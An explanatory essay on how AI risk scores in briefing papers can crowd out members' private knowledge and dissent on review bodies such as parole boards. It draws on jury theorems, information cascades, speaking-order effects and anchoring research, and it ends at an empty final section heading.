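# How quantified AI outputs shape deliberation in oversight committees

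## Review bodies, model scores and the question of dissent

A review body is a group that must examine a case together and approve, refuse or amend a decision. Examples include parole boards, bank risk committees, the panels that clear a spacecraft for launch and the ethics committees that pass or reject research on human subjects. One official could do most of this work faster and more cheaply. The usual reason for appointing several is that they hold different information. On a parole board, one member may have met the prisoner while the rest have only the file, and a psychologist will read a treatment report differently from a former police officer. Members also catch each other's mistakes and share responsibility for decisions that may go badly wrong in public. For research ethics committees, the US Code of Federal Regulations, under *IRB membership* (2020), requires at least five members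 "with varying backgrounds to promote complete and adequate review".

The case files that review bodies receive increasingly open with a score, probability or grade from a model built on past cases. Every member sees this evidence, which makes it a shared signal. Private information is what one member knows or has noticed about a case that the other members do not know. The group benefits from its size only if members share their private information, sometimes through dissent. Dissent is a member's stated disagreement with the view the group is moving towards, with or without a formal vote. Crowding out happens when a shared signal stops members from forming or voicing private information or dissent, or stops the group from giving it due weight.

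A model's score may still be the best single piece of evidence in the file. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) surveyed decades of research comparing formulas with professional judgement, and reported that the formula did better whenever both used the same data. A board that follows an accurate score may therefore be doing what it should, but a board whose members have stopped contributing will reach the same decision and often produce the same minutes.

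### From data to briefing paper

A model's final output depends on a series of choices, most of them made by people the board never meets. PATTERN, the US Federal Bureau of Prisons' risk tool, is a convenient example because its workings are public. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) sets out its scoring in full. PATTERN affects how much credit towards early release a prisoner can earn, but it does not decide parole.

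Nobody can observe all reoffending, so developers pick a record to stand in for it. PATTERN's general scale counts any new arrest (including for drunk driving) or return to federal custody within three years. COMPAS, a commercial tool in the US justice system, uses a new arrest within two years, according to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has a much narrower measure. It counts only people who receive a new prison sentence and enter prison to serve it within five years, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). A board member who reads "risk of reoffending" cannot tell which of these events the number refers to. None of the three measures includes crimes that led to no arrest. The scores also leave out anything about the prisoner that no form asked for;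 RisCanvi, for example, uses only 43 items per person.

The model turns those items into one figure, and the loss at this step is harder to see. Many different formulas fit the same past data about equally well. Singh and Castillo built 78 for Catalonia, with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups, and applied them to people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of those people, and the disagreements were mostly in cases close to the cut-off. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, which Singh and Castillo reasonably treat as good news. But a board that receives one model's answer cannot tell whether its case is one on which all the models would agree. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, cite the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, in which the pre-sentence report put the same man at high risk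 of sexual reoffending on one tool and at average risk on another.

A result given as a probability describes a group. Suppose that 60% of past prisoners with answers similar to one man's were arrested again. That rate depends on how the questionnaire sorted people, and another questionnaire would put him in a different group with a different rate. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) treats group risk as "a statistical property of the assessment process". The rate also leaves out whatever distinguishes him from the rest of his group. Some headline outputs are not probabilities. PATTERN adds up points, from −22 to 109 on the general scale for men. COMPAS scores run from one to ten and compare a person with other people, so an eight does not mean an 80% chance of anything. The developer's own guide, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications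 of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), treats scores of 1 to 4 on one scale as low because they lie below "average".

Officials also choose the cut-offs that convert PATTERN scores into risk categories. On the general scale for men, 39 points is low and 40 is medium. The difference matters because prisoners in the lower categories can earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of programmes they complete. The attorney general changed the cut-offs on the general scales in April 2022. Such a change can put a man in a different category even if his conduct and points stay the same. The categories also omit differences between scores within the same range, so 40 points and 54 points both count as medium.

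The label that remains can cover very different risks. Among men released in the 2019 fiscal year, 77.5% of those rated high on the general scale had a new arrest or a return to custody within three years. Of those rated high on the violence scale, 38.7% had a new arrest for violence, so most men with that label were not rearrested for what it warned of. A high-risk label is wrong more often when the event is rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) assumes a base rate of 3% and a tool that flags violent people four times as often as others. At that base rate, 30 of 1,000 defendants will be violent. If the tool flags 18 of them, it also flags about 146 of the other 970, and roughly one flag in nine is right. Greene and colleagues accept that sorting probabilities into bands discards information, but judges differ in how they read a raw probability, and a coarse label can make their decisions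 more consistent.

In the last step, a case officer copies the score and the label into a briefing paper, and the definition of the outcome may well be left behind in the manual. Greene and colleagues report that risk tools generally don't show how uncertain a level is, so a bare "72" can easily seem more precise than the evidence allows. The score can also reach a decision-maker twice. In Catalonia, the risk level feeds into evaluations by prison social workers, psychologists and lawyers, which the judge then considers. These professionals have already seen the score, so their seemingly separate opinions may partly repeat it.

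### One score, one missing fact

A hypothetical five-member parole board is reviewing the file of a man who has served time for a string of burglaries. The briefing paper opens with a score of 72 out of 100, labelled high. According to the tool's manual, 60% of past prisoners with scores near 72 were arrested again within three years, and the board usually refuses parole when it thinks a new arrest is more likely than not. One member, a retired probation officer, knows that the man committed all the burglaries with his older brother, who died in March. This information was not among the model's inputs.

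Suppose a model puts a man's risk of a new arrest at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the board knows a relevant fact that the model lacked. If that fact is half as common among men who are arrested again as among men who are not, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a risk of about 43%, and the board should grant parole. If it is four-fifths as common, the odds fall only to 1.2 to 1, a risk of about 55%, and the board should still refuse. Real boards don't have these ratios to hand, but the calculation shows that a relevant fact the model lacked may not change the decision.

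The score may also partly reflect the fact already, for instance if the tool has an up-to-date item on criminal associates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of a model's information A, for a person who already holds information H, as v(A, H) − v(H), which is the value of deciding with both minus the value of deciding with H alone. Similarly, v(A, H) − v(A) is the value the officer's knowledge adds for a board that already has the score.

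The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example in which that addition is large. As the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* describes it, a formula predicts that somebody will go to the movies, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician should ignore the formula. Meehl also warned, in a remark people quote less often, that clinicians rarely have anything as clear as a broken leg. Dawes and colleagues list studies in which the formula predicted more accurately even though the professionals had all of its inputs and other information too. However, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that where people have access to information outside the training data, there is reason to believe that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can make them unnecessary. The board has to discuss the brother's death to find out whether it is as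 relevant as the broken leg or just a good story.

There are three ways the meeting might go. In each of them the board refuses parole.

*The board weighs both and follows the score.* The officer tells her colleagues about the brother. They go back to the file, find that the man has been looking for new partners while in prison, and decide that his brother's death changes less than she thought. This is justified reliance. The members follow the score because it is the best guide they have, given everything they know between them. Their reliance stays justified even if the man would have kept out of trouble, as 45 in every 100 such men would at a risk of 55%.

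A score can keep a committee member from sharing relevant information. For example, an officer who knows something about a person's criminal associates may see "72, high", assume that the developers already accounted for associates, and not mention what she knows. Or she may plan to mention it but decide not to after two colleagues begin by citing the score.

*The member speaks, but the committee discounts what she says.* She describes the burglaries and the brother. The chair answers that a score of 72 is well inside the high band, and nobody asks her a question. The vote is four to one, or five to zero if she gives in.

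Crowding out is possible only if the officer stays silent or her colleagues dismiss her fact, and even then it is not certain. She may have kept quiet because the meeting was running late, or her colleagues may discount everything she tells them, whether or not they have a score. Calling either outcome crowding out requires evidence that the shared signal caused it.

### Why agreement with the model proves little

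Most of the vocabulary comes from research on individuals who work with AI. Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right; *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the words in this sense. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without the checking it needs. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition of *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it. Automation bias and over-reliance do not always occur together. A board with severe automation bias makes few visible errors if the model is good, and even a careful board over-relies, in the strict sense, whenever it follows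 a well-founded score that turns out to be wrong.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, users follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, much like a parole board that never asks what its members know. In the strong form, users know of the evidence and follow the system anyway, which resembles a board that hears about the brother and moves straight on.

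None of this shows up in an agreement rate. Suppose that two boards each decide 100 cases and each end up with the model in 92. On one board, the majority already leaned the model's way in 90 cases before seeing the score, and the members gave way in two of the other ten. On the other board the majority leaned the model's way in only 60, and gave way in 32 of the other 40. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define the level of reliance only over cases of disagreement:

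γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

Two boards' final decisions can both match the model's recommendations 92% of the time while one board's reliance on the model is 20% and the other's is 80%. Measuring reliance requires knowing what the human recommended before seeing the model's recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can infer reliance when the human's first view and the advice are the same.

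A board can have a sensible value of γ and still follow the model in the wrong cases. Two boards may both side with the model in half of their disagreements, but one does so where the model is the better guide and the other where a member knew better. Guo and colleagues compare a board's results with those of an ideal decision-maker and divide the shortfall into two parts. The reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and the discrimination loss, which does not refer to unfair treatment, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

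A measure built for one person does not cover a problem that arises in groups. Before seeing the score, four of the five members might already have decided to refuse parole based on the criminal record alone. The majority view then matches the model, so the case is excluded from γ, and the officer's fact can disappear from the discussion without changing the statistic.

Pennsylvania's parole board shows why a high agreement rate is not enough to establish that a committee reviews recommendations carefully, although the recommendations in this case came from human interviewers rather than a model. Dawes and colleagues describe 743 decisions from the late 1970s, in which the board departed from its interviewer's recommendation once. The 742 matches could mean that the members examined every recommendation and found it sound, or that they approved them without scrutiny. The interviewers' ratings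 turned out to have almost no relation to how parolees behaved (the largest correlation was .06), which makes the first explanation less plausible.

To tell the three meetings apart, an observer would need to know what each member thought, and why, before the score appeared. Experimenters ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of the change. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's. The first answer has to come before the score because a number seen earlier can pull a later numerical judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. For a board, the written first views would show that the officer had the fact, and a record of the discussion would show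 whether she raised it and whether anyone took it up.

That would distinguish silence from speech, but showing that the score caused the silence requires comparing similar panels with the same file and the same scattered facts, some with the score and some without. If officers mention the brother when the file has no score but not when it has one, the score is keeping that fact out of the discussion.

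Observers have the most difficulty telling whether the board weighed a fact and found it weak or dismissed it without weighing it. Minutes help only a little, since a board can write "we considered the brother's death" in both cases. An observer needs an independent estimate of how much the fact should have counted, and the natural source is what happened to similar men after release. But those outcomes are missing for men who were refused parole, because nobody finds out what they would have done if released.

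## Voting theory and the cost of following a shared score

A theorist, unlike an observer of a real board, can stipulate what each member knows and which decision is correct, and an experimenter can set up similar facts in a laboratory. The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If every member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the group becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

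For an odd number n of members who are each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k of them are right. If p is 0.65, the majority is right 71.8% of the time with three members, 80.0% with seven and 88.7% with fifteen. The group does better than a single member because members tend to make mistakes on different cases.

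According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem assumes that all members are equally competent and better than chance, that they vote independently, and that each picks exactly one of two options. Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another still make correlated errors if the same witness report, the same training or the same noisy room has affected them all. A headline output that every member reads is another common cause of correlated errors.

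### One signal that everybody sees

*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) adds a common cause to Condorcet's set-up. Each of n committee members receives a private signal about which option is correct, and this signal is right with probability p. All members also see a shared signal that is right with probability q. The signals are independent, members vote simultaneously without talking, and everyone wants the committee to be right. Kawamura and Vlaseros call the shared signal expert information when q is larger than p. They give briefing materials as an example, and a model's score also fits the description.

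A pattern of voting is an equilibrium if no member can get a better result by changing only her own vote. In what Kawamura and Vlaseros call the obedient equilibrium, everybody votes for the option that the shared signal favours. A member whose private signal favours the other option has no reason to vote for it, since her vote alone cannot change the result. The committee is then exactly as accurate as the shared signal, however many members it has.

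Having every member vote on her private signal is not an equilibrium when the shared signal's accuracy, q, is larger than the private signal's, p. A member's vote matters only when her colleagues have split evenly. If they all voted on their private signals, those signals would cancel out in an even split, leaving her with her own signal and the more accurate shared one. She should therefore vote with the shared one. In the better, mixed equilibrium, members whose two signals agree vote accordingly, while those whose signals conflict usually follow their private signal but occasionally follow the shared one.

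Suppose each member's own signal is right 65% of the time (p = 0.65) and the shared signal is right 70% of the time (q = 0.70). When the two conflict, members in the better equilibrium follow their own signal 93.8% of the time on a committee of seven and 97.5% of the time on a committee of fifteen. The smaller committee is then right 80.3% of the time and the larger one 88.8%, barely more than if they ignored the shared signal. Committees of either size that always follow the shared signal are right 70% of the time, so a committee of fifteen can lose almost 19 percentage points of accuracy by following a signal that is better than any one member's.

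Kawamura and Vlaseros also derive the accuracy above which all members should follow the shared signal, provided that they all vote by the same rule:

q̄ = r^((n + 1)/2) / (1 + r^((n + 1)/2)), where r = p/(1 − p)

The term r is the odds that one private signal is right, here about 1.86 to 1. Seven members need four votes to defeat the shared signal, each from a member whose private signal contradicts it. Four contrary signals together have odds of about 11.9 to 1, the same as a shared signal that is right about 92% of the time. Fifteen members need eight votes, which raises the threshold to about 99%.

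The accuracy lost by following the shared signal shrinks well before q reaches the threshold. Kawamura and Vlaseros chose 65% and 70% to give their subjects a strong reason not to follow it. If the shared signal were right 85% of the time, seven members who followed it would beat seven who ignored it by five points, and the better equilibrium would add only another 0.7 points. Discussion would help more, since seven members who revealed all their private signals and weighed them correctly against the shared one would be right 88.3% of the time.

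For a parole board, the relevant q is the score's accuracy in cases like the one it is deciding, which may be well below the tool's overall accuracy. The score for the hypothetical burglar whose brother died implied a 60% risk of a new arrest, so a prediction that he will be arrested again has only a 60% chance of being right.

### The laboratory test

Kawamura and Vlaseros ran this game with 309 participants at the University of Edinburgh. In each round a computer hid a prize in a blue or a yellow box, and each committee chose a colour by majority vote. Every member earned 100 points if the committee was right and 5 if it was wrong. Private signals were right 65% of the time. After ten rounds with private signals only, each committee played 60 rounds under one treatment, with the same members throughout. Participants saw the vote count and the correct answer after every round. The instructions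 gave the accuracy of both signals and used the neutral term "public information" for the shared one.

| Committee size | Shared signal | Members kept their own signal in a conflict | Decisions matching the shared signal | Decisions that were right | Right if all had voted their own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | – | – | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| 7 | 70% accurate | 35% | 97.8% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
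| 15 | none | – | – | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| 15 | 70% accurate | 31% | 100% | 70.0% | 88.3% |
| 15 | 70% accurate, stated once at the start | 60% | 92.2% | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| 15 | 60% accurate | 82% | 73.9% | 75.0% | 90.6% |

In the better equilibrium, about 67% of decisions would have matched the 70% signal. The committees of fifteen followed it in all 360 of their decisions, and the feedback barely changed how members voted. Of the 90 people on those committees, 23 never voted against the signal.

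The shared signal clearly reduced accuracy only in the larger committees. Committees of fifteen were right 70.0% of the time with the shared signal and 82.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, though based on only nine committees. Committees of seven did slightly better with the shared signal, but the difference was not significant. The committees without it lost much of their advantage because about 15% of the time their members voted against the only evidence they had.

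To find out why, Kawamura and Vlaseros ended some sessions by asking members of fifteen-person committees how a computer should vote on everyone's behalf, with money at stake. It could use all fifteen private signals, which would be right 88.7% of the time, or the shared signal alone, which would be right 70% of the time. On the committees that had played with the 70% signal, only 40% of members chose the private signals. Many participants evidently did not realise how much accuracy comes from combining weak evidence. Those who did, judging by their answers to this question and a similar one, kept to their own signal in 46% of the cases where it conflicted with the shared one, compared with 21% for the rest. Most of them also expected the majority to get the question wrong, and a member who expects that may reasonably conclude that her vote will make no difference.

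Two further treatments show how little deference it takes to sway a committee. In one, Kawamura and Vlaseros made the shared signal less conspicuous. They told members once, at the start, that the prize would be in the blue box 70% of the time, and afterwards showed only private signals on the screen. Members then kept to their own signal in 60% of conflicts, about twice as often as before, yet 92% of decisions still went the way of the shared information. The arithmetic explains why. When the shared signal is wrong, 35% of members have a private signal that is wrong too. If 40% of the others defer, the wrong option gets about 61% of the votes. Deference by just 23% of the others would be enough to bring the vote level. (The 80.6% accuracy in this treatment owes a good deal to luck, since the blue box happened to hold the prize in 75% of rounds. A rough adjustment by Kawamura and Vlaseros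 brings it down to 71%.)

In the other treatment, the shared signal was right only 60% of the time, so members should have ignored it. They nearly did, voting with their private signal 90% of the time across all rounds, almost exactly as often as members who had no shared signal. But their committees fell almost 16 points short of the accuracy their private signals made possible, while committees with no shared signal fell only 5 points short. This is probably because the shared signal led members who voted against their own evidence to vote the same way, whereas members without one departed from their evidence in different directions. With only three committees in each treatment, the result is suggestive at best, but a poor score could make a board less accurate even if each member appears to vote independently.

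### Silent members and separate evidence

The participants could not talk to each other, so the experiment does not closely resemble a meeting. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest that their model can also describe a committee that has already deliberated. In that case, the shared signal represents everything the members have told each other, and the private signals represent whatever they have not managed to communicate. This interpretation fits a board that hears forty cases a day better than one that can spend an afternoon on each.

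Silence also does more damage when one member holds all the extra evidence. In the experiment, everyone had a private signal, so voting on it was enough to bring it into the decision. On the hypothetical parole board, only the retired probation officer knows about the brother. If she votes on what she knows but says nothing, she loses four to one. She can change the outcome only by speaking and persuading at least two colleagues.

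The assumption that matters most for model scores, however, is that the members' signals are independent of the shared one. Many board members have only the case file, and the model has already processed much of it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out what happens to Condorcet's theorem then. They imagine an ideal observer who draws the best possible conclusion from the shared evidence. Even this observer is sometimes wrong, because evidence can mislead: the wind may blow an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Let e be the probability that the evidence points the right way, and c the probability that a member reads it as the ideal observer would. If both are the same whichever answer is true, the majority is right with probability

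eM + (1 − e)(1 − M), where M = P(n, c)

Suppose that e is 0.70 and c is 0.875. Each member is then right 65% of the time, the same rate as the participants in Edinburgh. But a majority vote of seven members is right 69.8% of the time, not 80.0%, and a majority vote of fifteen is right 70.0% of the time, not 88.7%. Extra members make the group more likely to read the file correctly, but they don't help when the file itself is misleading. Measuring only the accuracy of individual members would not distinguish the two kinds of committee.

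If a model predicts from the file about as accurately as an ideal observer, a board that merely rereads the same file loses nothing by following the score and may well do worse by overruling it. The research that Dawes and colleagues surveyed is consistent with this. The case for independent judgement therefore depends on members having information that the model lacked. This can be as simple as knowing that the file attributes another man's conviction to the prisoner.

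Shared evidence also makes a unanimous vote less informative. Suppose both answers were equally likely at the outset. If seven members have separate evidence and are each right 65% of the time, the probability that they are right when they all agree is 98.7%. If the seven in the Dietrich and List example all agree, the probability is 70%, the same as for one ideal reader. When board members all read the same score and then vote five to nil, their vote may add very little to the information in the score.

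Most boards fall somewhere between these extremes, and even moderate correlation makes members much more likely to be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all fourteen would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In the simulation, this happens about once in 2,000 questions with a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 67 with a correlation of 0.5. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that when errors are correlated, the error rate of a majority vote stops falling at some level above zero, however large the committee becomes. Both papers are about AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally to people.

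### Speaking in turn

Committee members usually give their views in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. This can start an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each person ignores her own information because the earlier decisions outweigh it. Kawamura and Vlaseros trace the idea to two papers from 1992, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Suppose board members announce their verdicts in turn. Each wants her own verdict to be right and has a private signal that is 65% accurate. If the first two both say "refuse", their verdicts outweigh the third member's signal, so she says "refuse" even if her signal points the other way. The fourth member therefore learns nothing from the third's verdict and is in the same position. If members whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal, a long line of speakers settles on the right answer 77.5%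 of the time.

If everyone sees a shared score that is right 70% of the time, the cascade begins with the first speaker. She follows the score even when her own signal conflicts with it, because the score is more reliable. Her verdict therefore reveals nothing about her signal, so the second member faces the same choice, as does everyone after him. The board is right 70% of the time, and its members never reveal their private information, even though each has reasoned correctly.

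This account assumes that each member cares only about her own verdict, but board members share responsibility for one decision. Later theorists have modelled this shared decision too. Kawamura and Vlaseros also cite a laboratory experiment by Hung and Plott (2001), in which people voted in sequence under majority rule. Some herding occurred, and the groups did worse than they would have if everyone had voted on their own signal.

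Cascades of this kind happen only when members announce verdicts without giving their evidence. The probation officer's colleagues learn nothing about the brother if she just says "refuse". But if she tells them he is dead, they can weigh that fact themselves, even if she then votes with the score.

A board member who doubts a score may keep quiet to protect her reputation. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of economic theory, describes a model in which two experts speak in turn and want to look able. Able experts all receive the same signal and less able ones receive noise, so disagreement is a sign that at least one of the two is not able. The second expert may therefore repeat the first one's view whatever her own signal. A board member has the same motive to keep her doubt to herself if she believes that competent people agree with the score.

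### The advantage of the first speaker

In a cascade, later speakers disregard what they know. In two other models, the first speaker has outsized influence even though everyone keeps listening and nobody discards a view outright. This effect is called anchoring in both models, but it comes from the order of speaking and doesn't require a number to have a psychological pull on anyone's judgement.

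Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, consider a group that must agree on a number. The members regard each other as equally reliable. They speak in a fixed order, and after each speech everyone else moves halfway towards the figure they just heard. They repeat the round until they agree. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that each member's initial view counts half as much towards the final figure as the previous speaker's. With five members, the weights are about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

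The order in which members speak could decide a parole case. Suppose that one of five board members puts a prisoner's risk of a new arrest at 70% and the other four put it at 40%. The group settles on 55% if she speaks first and 41% if she speaks last. A board that refuses parole whenever the risk exceeds 50% would keep him in prison in the first case and release him in the second, on the same evidence.

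The effect arises because only the first speaker announces an opinion that no one else has influenced. The second has already moved halfway towards her when he speaks, and the third has moved twice. Their statements partly repeat hers, yet the others treat each one as new information. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad describe such members as boundedly rational, which seems right, since a fully rational member would remember that her colleagues had already shifted and discount their statements accordingly. In simulations with members of unequal reliability, the first speaker keeps an advantage, though a smaller one, even when everyone else is more reliable. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad say they searched the literature and found no established empirical evidence for this effect.

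*Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation* (Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2024) compares the effects of speaking order and personal influence in simulated groups of 3 to 99 members. Each member starts with a random ranking of three options and a random weight, which determines how far the others move towards her ranking when she announces it. After several rounds, the group takes a majority vote between each pair of options, and Braun and colleagues measure how far the resulting ranking is from each member's original one. Speaking first brings the outcome closer to a member's original ranking by 21.7 percentage points of the maximum distance, while having the highest weight brings it closer by only 2.4 points. In groups of 51, the second speaker has an advantage of 10.5 points over the last, the third 4.8 and the fourth 1.5.

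In groups of three, the member with the highest weight has more influence than the first speaker, but in groups of seven the first speaker has more. Speaking first gives no advantage to a member the others hardly trust. When Braun and colleagues assume that members trust themselves at least as much as they trust anyone else, the benefit of speaking first drops from 21.7 points to 4.7. Experienced board members may well resemble these self-trusting members more than members who move freely towards every speaker.

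### The score as first speaker

A score at the top of a briefing paper resembles a first speaker in the way that matters most in these models, because every member sees it before hearing any colleague. Nobody then states an opinion that the score hasn't influenced. If the five members in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model each move halfway towards the score before the discussion starts, the score ends up with half of the total weight, the first person to speak with about 26%, and the last with less than 2%. If the chair then opens the meeting by quoting the score, the score's influence and the chair's reinforce each other.

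A score stays fixed when members object, whereas a first speaker in the models listens to the others and shifts towards them, which limits her influence. If members return to the briefing paper in every round and move halfway towards the score each time, the group converges on the score, whatever its members believed at the start. Members also have no way to question the reasons behind a bare score, as they could with a colleague who opened the discussion.

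These results alone do not show that the score has too much influence. In the models, the first speaker's advantage is a distortion because she knows no more than the others, but a good score may carry much more information than any one member has. With the accuracies from the Edinburgh experiment, the score carries about as much information as 1.4 members' private signals, or roughly a fifth of all the evidence before a board of five. Giving it half the weight in the decision would then be far too much. Half would be about right for a score that is correct 95% of the time, provided that the members' own evidence is independent of it. If they have only reread the file, the score may warrant more than half.

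## Experiments on how far an AI number pulls individual judgement

Any model of deliberation needs an assumption about how far a member's judgement moves towards a number she has just seen. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, first with numbers that carried no information and more recently with the output of AI systems. Most of the experiments test people one at a time, so they measure the judgement each member brings to a meeting rather than the committee's decision.

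### The standard experiment

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known version in 1974. According to Jason Collins (2025) in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then gave their own estimate. The typical estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) calls the two steps the comparative and the absolute judgement. Some later experiments omit the comparative question and only show people the number, which is closer to a board member reading a score at the top of a briefing paper.

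The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, expresses the effect as a fraction:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36, so every ten points on the wheel moved the typical answer by about three and a half. An index near zero means that the anchor had no effect, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains. An index of 1 would mean that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The right index is zero for a rigged wheel but not for a risk score from a reasonably accurate model, and most of the disagreement about anchoring on AI stems from this difference.

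### Why an arbitrary number has any effect

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards answers they find more plausible, and stop too soon. Later psychologists proposed selective accessibility, in which asking whether the answer could equal the anchor makes people think of facts that fit it, and they still have those facts in mind when they make their own estimate. A parole board member who wonders whether a man's risk really is 72% may think of his missed appointments before she thinks of his job offer.

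According to scale distortion theory, the anchor changes only how people use the response scale, not what they believe. After seeing a 72, the member rates the man's danger as 60 rather than 45, even though she thinks he is exactly as dangerous as before. Alternatively, people may treat the number as a hint. Collins points out that someone asked whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died may assume that the questioner chose 75 for a reason.

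Selective recall would be the most damaging of these effects for a review body, because the score would influence which facts members think of and can therefore share. A change of scale might do no harm when members vote yes or no without naming a figure, but it would matter on a board that refuses parole above a fixed percentage. Members who take the score as a hint are acting reasonably if the score is a good guide.

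Researchers have not settled why anchors affect judgement. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which a plaintiff's higher demand raised the damages that people awarded without changing how badly they thought the plaintiff had suffered. This result fits the idea that an anchor changes the scale people use better than the idea that they take it as a hint. Selective recall predicts a stronger effect when people are first asked whether the right figure is above or below the anchor, but when Bystranowski and colleagues pooled the legal experiments that had a control group, asking this made no difference. The evidence on insufficient adjustment is also mixed. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor, whereas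 a large recent experiment, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, found a pattern of results that fits insufficient adjustment better than selective recall. Several of these processes may well be real and operate in different settings.

### How strong the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, combines 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If both groups' estimates follow bell curves, a gap of this size means that a random person from the higher group gives a larger estimate than a random person from the lower group about 72% of the time. The effect stays large after extensive corrections for publication bias, which is journals' tendency to publish positive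 results.

Results vary widely around the average, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. The effect was smaller, or absent, when people saw the number only in passing, when it measured something other than the quantity they were judging, or when it was random. It was also smaller when researchers paid people for accuracy or tried to correct the bias. The first three conditions don't generally apply to a risk score in a briefing paper, because it is prominent, it usually measures what the board must judge, and nobody thinks it is random.

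Studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what weakened the effect in any of them. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore varied the conditions deliberately, in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published before data collection) with 1,968 participants. Anchors had a larger effect when they were more extreme or when people saw them while mentally occupied with something else. Debiasing reduced the effect, as did making the anchor less informative about the answer. The effect was also smaller for people who felt they knew more about the subject. Payment for accuracy made little or no difference this time, and neither did a page break between the anchor and the estimate, so putting the AI score on a separate sheet may do little to reduce its influence.

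The finding that mental load affects anchoring is not well established, though it would matter to a board with forty cases to review. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of well-known anchoring experiments, with 657 participants in all. Anchoring was robust, but neither mental load nor warning people beforehand changed it.

### Judges and other professionals

The legal experiments come closer to board members' work than asking students to guess at African membership of the UN. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were judges, lawyers, arbitrators or law students. Participants chose prison terms or sums of damages. Those who first saw an anchor, such as a prosecutor's demand, gave answers that differed on average by 0.58 standard deviations from the answers of those who saw none. The gap between people who saw high anchors and those who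 saw low ones was 0.91 standard deviations. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished reduces these figures to 0.40 and 0.62.

Professionals' judgements moved slightly less than lay people's in both kinds of study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Limiting answers to a fixed range, as sentencing law often does, did not consistently reduce the number's effect. Showing people a second, competing number seemed to reduce it in studies with a control group but not in the others.

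Irrelevant numbers, such as an award in an unrelated case, still moved answers by 0.52 standard deviations against a control group and by 0.72 between high and low anchors, before any correction for publication bias. Bystranowski and colleagues also describe experiments in which participants sentenced defendants in line with a prosecutor's demand even though they knew the figure was random, which is hard to see as a sensible use of evidence. If professionals give weight to a number they know is meaningless, they might well give too much weight to a meaningful one.

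### The weight people give to AI advice

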